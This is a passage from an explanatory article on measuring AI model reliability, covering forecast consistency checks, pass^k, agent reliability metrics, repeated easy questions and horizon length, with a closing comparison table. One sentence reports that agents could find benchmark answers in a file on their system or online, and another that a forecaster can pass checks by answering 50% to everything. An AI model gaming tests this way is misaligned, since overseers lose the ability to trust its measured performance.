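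Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different market, in which a trader can change the model's prices. A trader who moves an event's price from q to p receives ln(p/q) if that event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. In the example, the trader's best strategy is to lower the event's price from 0.6 to about 0.55 and its negation's from 0.5 to about 0.45. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.086 on the first trade and gains 0.096 on the second, for a total profit of about 0.01. The total is about the same if the event doesn't happen.

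For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is 0 when a and b add up to 1. When a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, it is 0.0102, just above the 0.01 threshold that Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check.

The logarithms make V higher for contradictions near certainty. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V for these probabilities is about 0.057, more than five times as high. This seems reasonable, because one answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other implies a 1% chance.

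The trader's prices of 0.55 and 0.45 are consistent, but they aren't necessarily better forecasts. If the event's true chance is 0.7, the model's original 0.6 was closer.

### How well consistency tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten kinds of check. They compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known by then. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The table shows how strongly the arbitrage profit correlated with the Brier score for some of the checks.

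| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of both events = chance of the first × chance of the second given the first | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on the chance that at least one of two events happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on the MMLU exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks were only somewhat more informative than a general test of ability. The negation check, which is the easiest to explain and apply, was unreliable.

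Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with the trader's consistent prices. It did better on the checks they used to correct it, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Consistency is therefore more useful as a test of a model than as a training target.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for contradictions across a whole set of answers at once. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two add up to 0.7833, so someone betting against the model could guarantee a profit of $0.011 per dollar bet. The example with 0.6 and 0.5 would guarantee $0.05 per dollar.

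They asked 15 models for such probabilities on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation may overstate the link, because some models could have seen the real stock prices in training, which would make their answers both more accurate and more consistent.

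Contradictions increased when questions linked several days or several stocks. Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. The sets with more logical links still produced more incoherence. This suggests that incoherence may be a problem in long work, where many conclusions depend on one another.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's totals were off by an average of 0.29 when the researchers calculated the probabilities from the first token of its answer, and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words.

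These studies compare answers to separate questions, not claims within one long piece of work. Applying their checks to a long report would require identifying its claims and working out how they are related. A report with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs of claims, and checking every pair could still miss a contradiction that appears only when three claims are considered together.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

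Repeating the same task tests another kind of consistency. The usual measure of ability, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts will almost always succeed, but all eight will succeed only 43% of the time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the relevant measure when a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt, but it is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt affects a customer.

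Real tasks differ in difficulty, so pass^k is usually higher than this formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o handled 61% of simulated shop customers' requests on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. With a 61% chance of success on every request, it would have handled only 2% on all eight. It must have handled some requests almost every time and others much less reliably.

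For the same reason, pass^k doesn't predict success on longer work. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Its pass^8 is 90%, but the agent will complete only 43% of projects that consist of eight different tasks chosen at random.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Its twelve metrics cover four qualities.

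| Quality | What the metrics compare or count |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success after tool failures, changes in data format, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
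| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. The consistency of results on a task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that fails all five scores 1. Success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.64, although their error-incoherence is 0.1 and 0.9.

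The paper concludes that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the updated results, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because of how the scale works, since an agent that fails five tasks in six still scores 0.69. The most reliable agent falls less than half as far short of a perfect score as the least reliable one. Still, some aspects of reliability improved less than others. Agents' stated confidence came to match their success rates better, but they remained inconsistent across runs and sensitive to how people worded a request.

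The tracker also corrects two problems in the original study. An error in the formula gave any task with mixed results a consistency score of zero, and agents could find the GAIA answers in a file on their own system or in copies online. After the researchers fixed both problems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the tracker, were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Both companies have since released stronger models. The study leaves the build-up of errors over long sessions to future work.

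### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of newer models on much simpler questions. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers.

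The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 points on a single try and by 29 points on all 16.

Inconsistency explains only part of this drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times. Almost all its errors were repeatable, so a vote among its answers would hardly help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong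 every time.

The test overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Individual human testers correctly answered 91% of the questions they saw, but Kelly and colleagues did not test them repeatedly. Every question takes a single turn, so the test does not cover chains of steps.

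### Predicting failure at greater length

Khanal and colleagues tested the reliability of ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. The models attempted the tasks three times each in two set-ups. On software tasks, the average score, which gave credit for partial success, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some models also moved several places in the rankings between medium and very long tasks, so the best model on a short test may not be the best for long work.

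Fitting a curve to results at several lengths can help predict reliability over longer work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell geometrically with length, as in the pⁿ model, and that the researchers could foresee the later collapse from short runs only by fitting the curve. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, so a curve fitted to one kind of task may not predict success on another. On METR's tasks, success falls more slowly than a constant rate of decline predicts, so a geometric curve would underestimate success on the longest tasks.

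Khanal and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no answer key. They measure how varied an agent's tool use is over five steps and look for a sudden rise, which they call a meltdown. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to more ambitious strategies. However, the measure would miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over, because its tool use doesn't vary.

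### Why coherence does not establish truth

If statements contradict one another, at least one is false, but consistent statements can be false too. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Agents can also be consistently wrong. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 13% of tasks right and the most accurate got 79%, but both scored 0.84 for the consistency of their results.

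The tax company's system could pass many consistency checks. Suppose the company had 10,000 customers last year, of whom 8,500 renewed, and the 30-day rule lists 9,000 as churned. The system would report that 90% of customers left and 10% stayed, and these figures add up to 100%. It could also give the same answer when the question is reworded.

Comparing the list with the billing records would expose the mistake, because 9,000 lost customers and 8,500 renewals can't both come from a total of 10,000. This is still only a consistency check, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. It works because the renewal count comes from a source that the 30-day rule didn't affect.

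Benchmark answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, an agent that was confident in a correct answer could be marked wrong and therefore appear overconfident.

### How the measures compare

No existing measure does all three of these things: detect hidden faults, work without an answer key, and reliably predict performance on longer work. Horizon length is the most informative about longer work, but someone has to grade the tasks. Logical checks and the reconstruction score need no answer key, but a good early result on either is weak evidence about later performance.

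| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Tested on frontier models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical checks and arbitrage profit | Questions with known logical links | Answers that contradict one another | False answers that fit together | Partly, in a 2026 test of 15 models on stock forecasts |
| pass^k | Repeated runs and a way to grade them | Success that depends on luck | Failures on longer or different tasks | Yes on short questions, but only older models on agent tasks |
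| Twelve agent metrics | Repeated runs, altered conditions and graded tasks | Unstable results, misplaced confidence and broken rules | Errors that build up over long sessions | Up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have replaced |
| Humanity's First Exam | Repeated answers to groups of similar questions, with a key | Lapses on easy tasks | Anything that takes more than one turn | Yes, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
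| Horizon length | Graded tasks of many lengths, with human working times | The task length at which success falls to a chosen level | Where a run went wrong and why | Yes, but most human times for the longest tasks are estimates |
| Reconstruction score | Reversible edits and a program that compares documents | Lasting damage to a document | Poor edits that are easy to undo, and losses from summarising | Up to GPT 5.4, from March 2026 |
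| Amplification factor | Access to the model's internal calculations | Small errors that grow from step to step | Wrong definitions and sudden changes of direction | No, only on models with one or two billion parameters |
| Error-incoherence | Many runs of each task and an answer key | The share of error that varies between runs | The size of the error, and how errors within a run are related | Only on models from the summer of 2025 |
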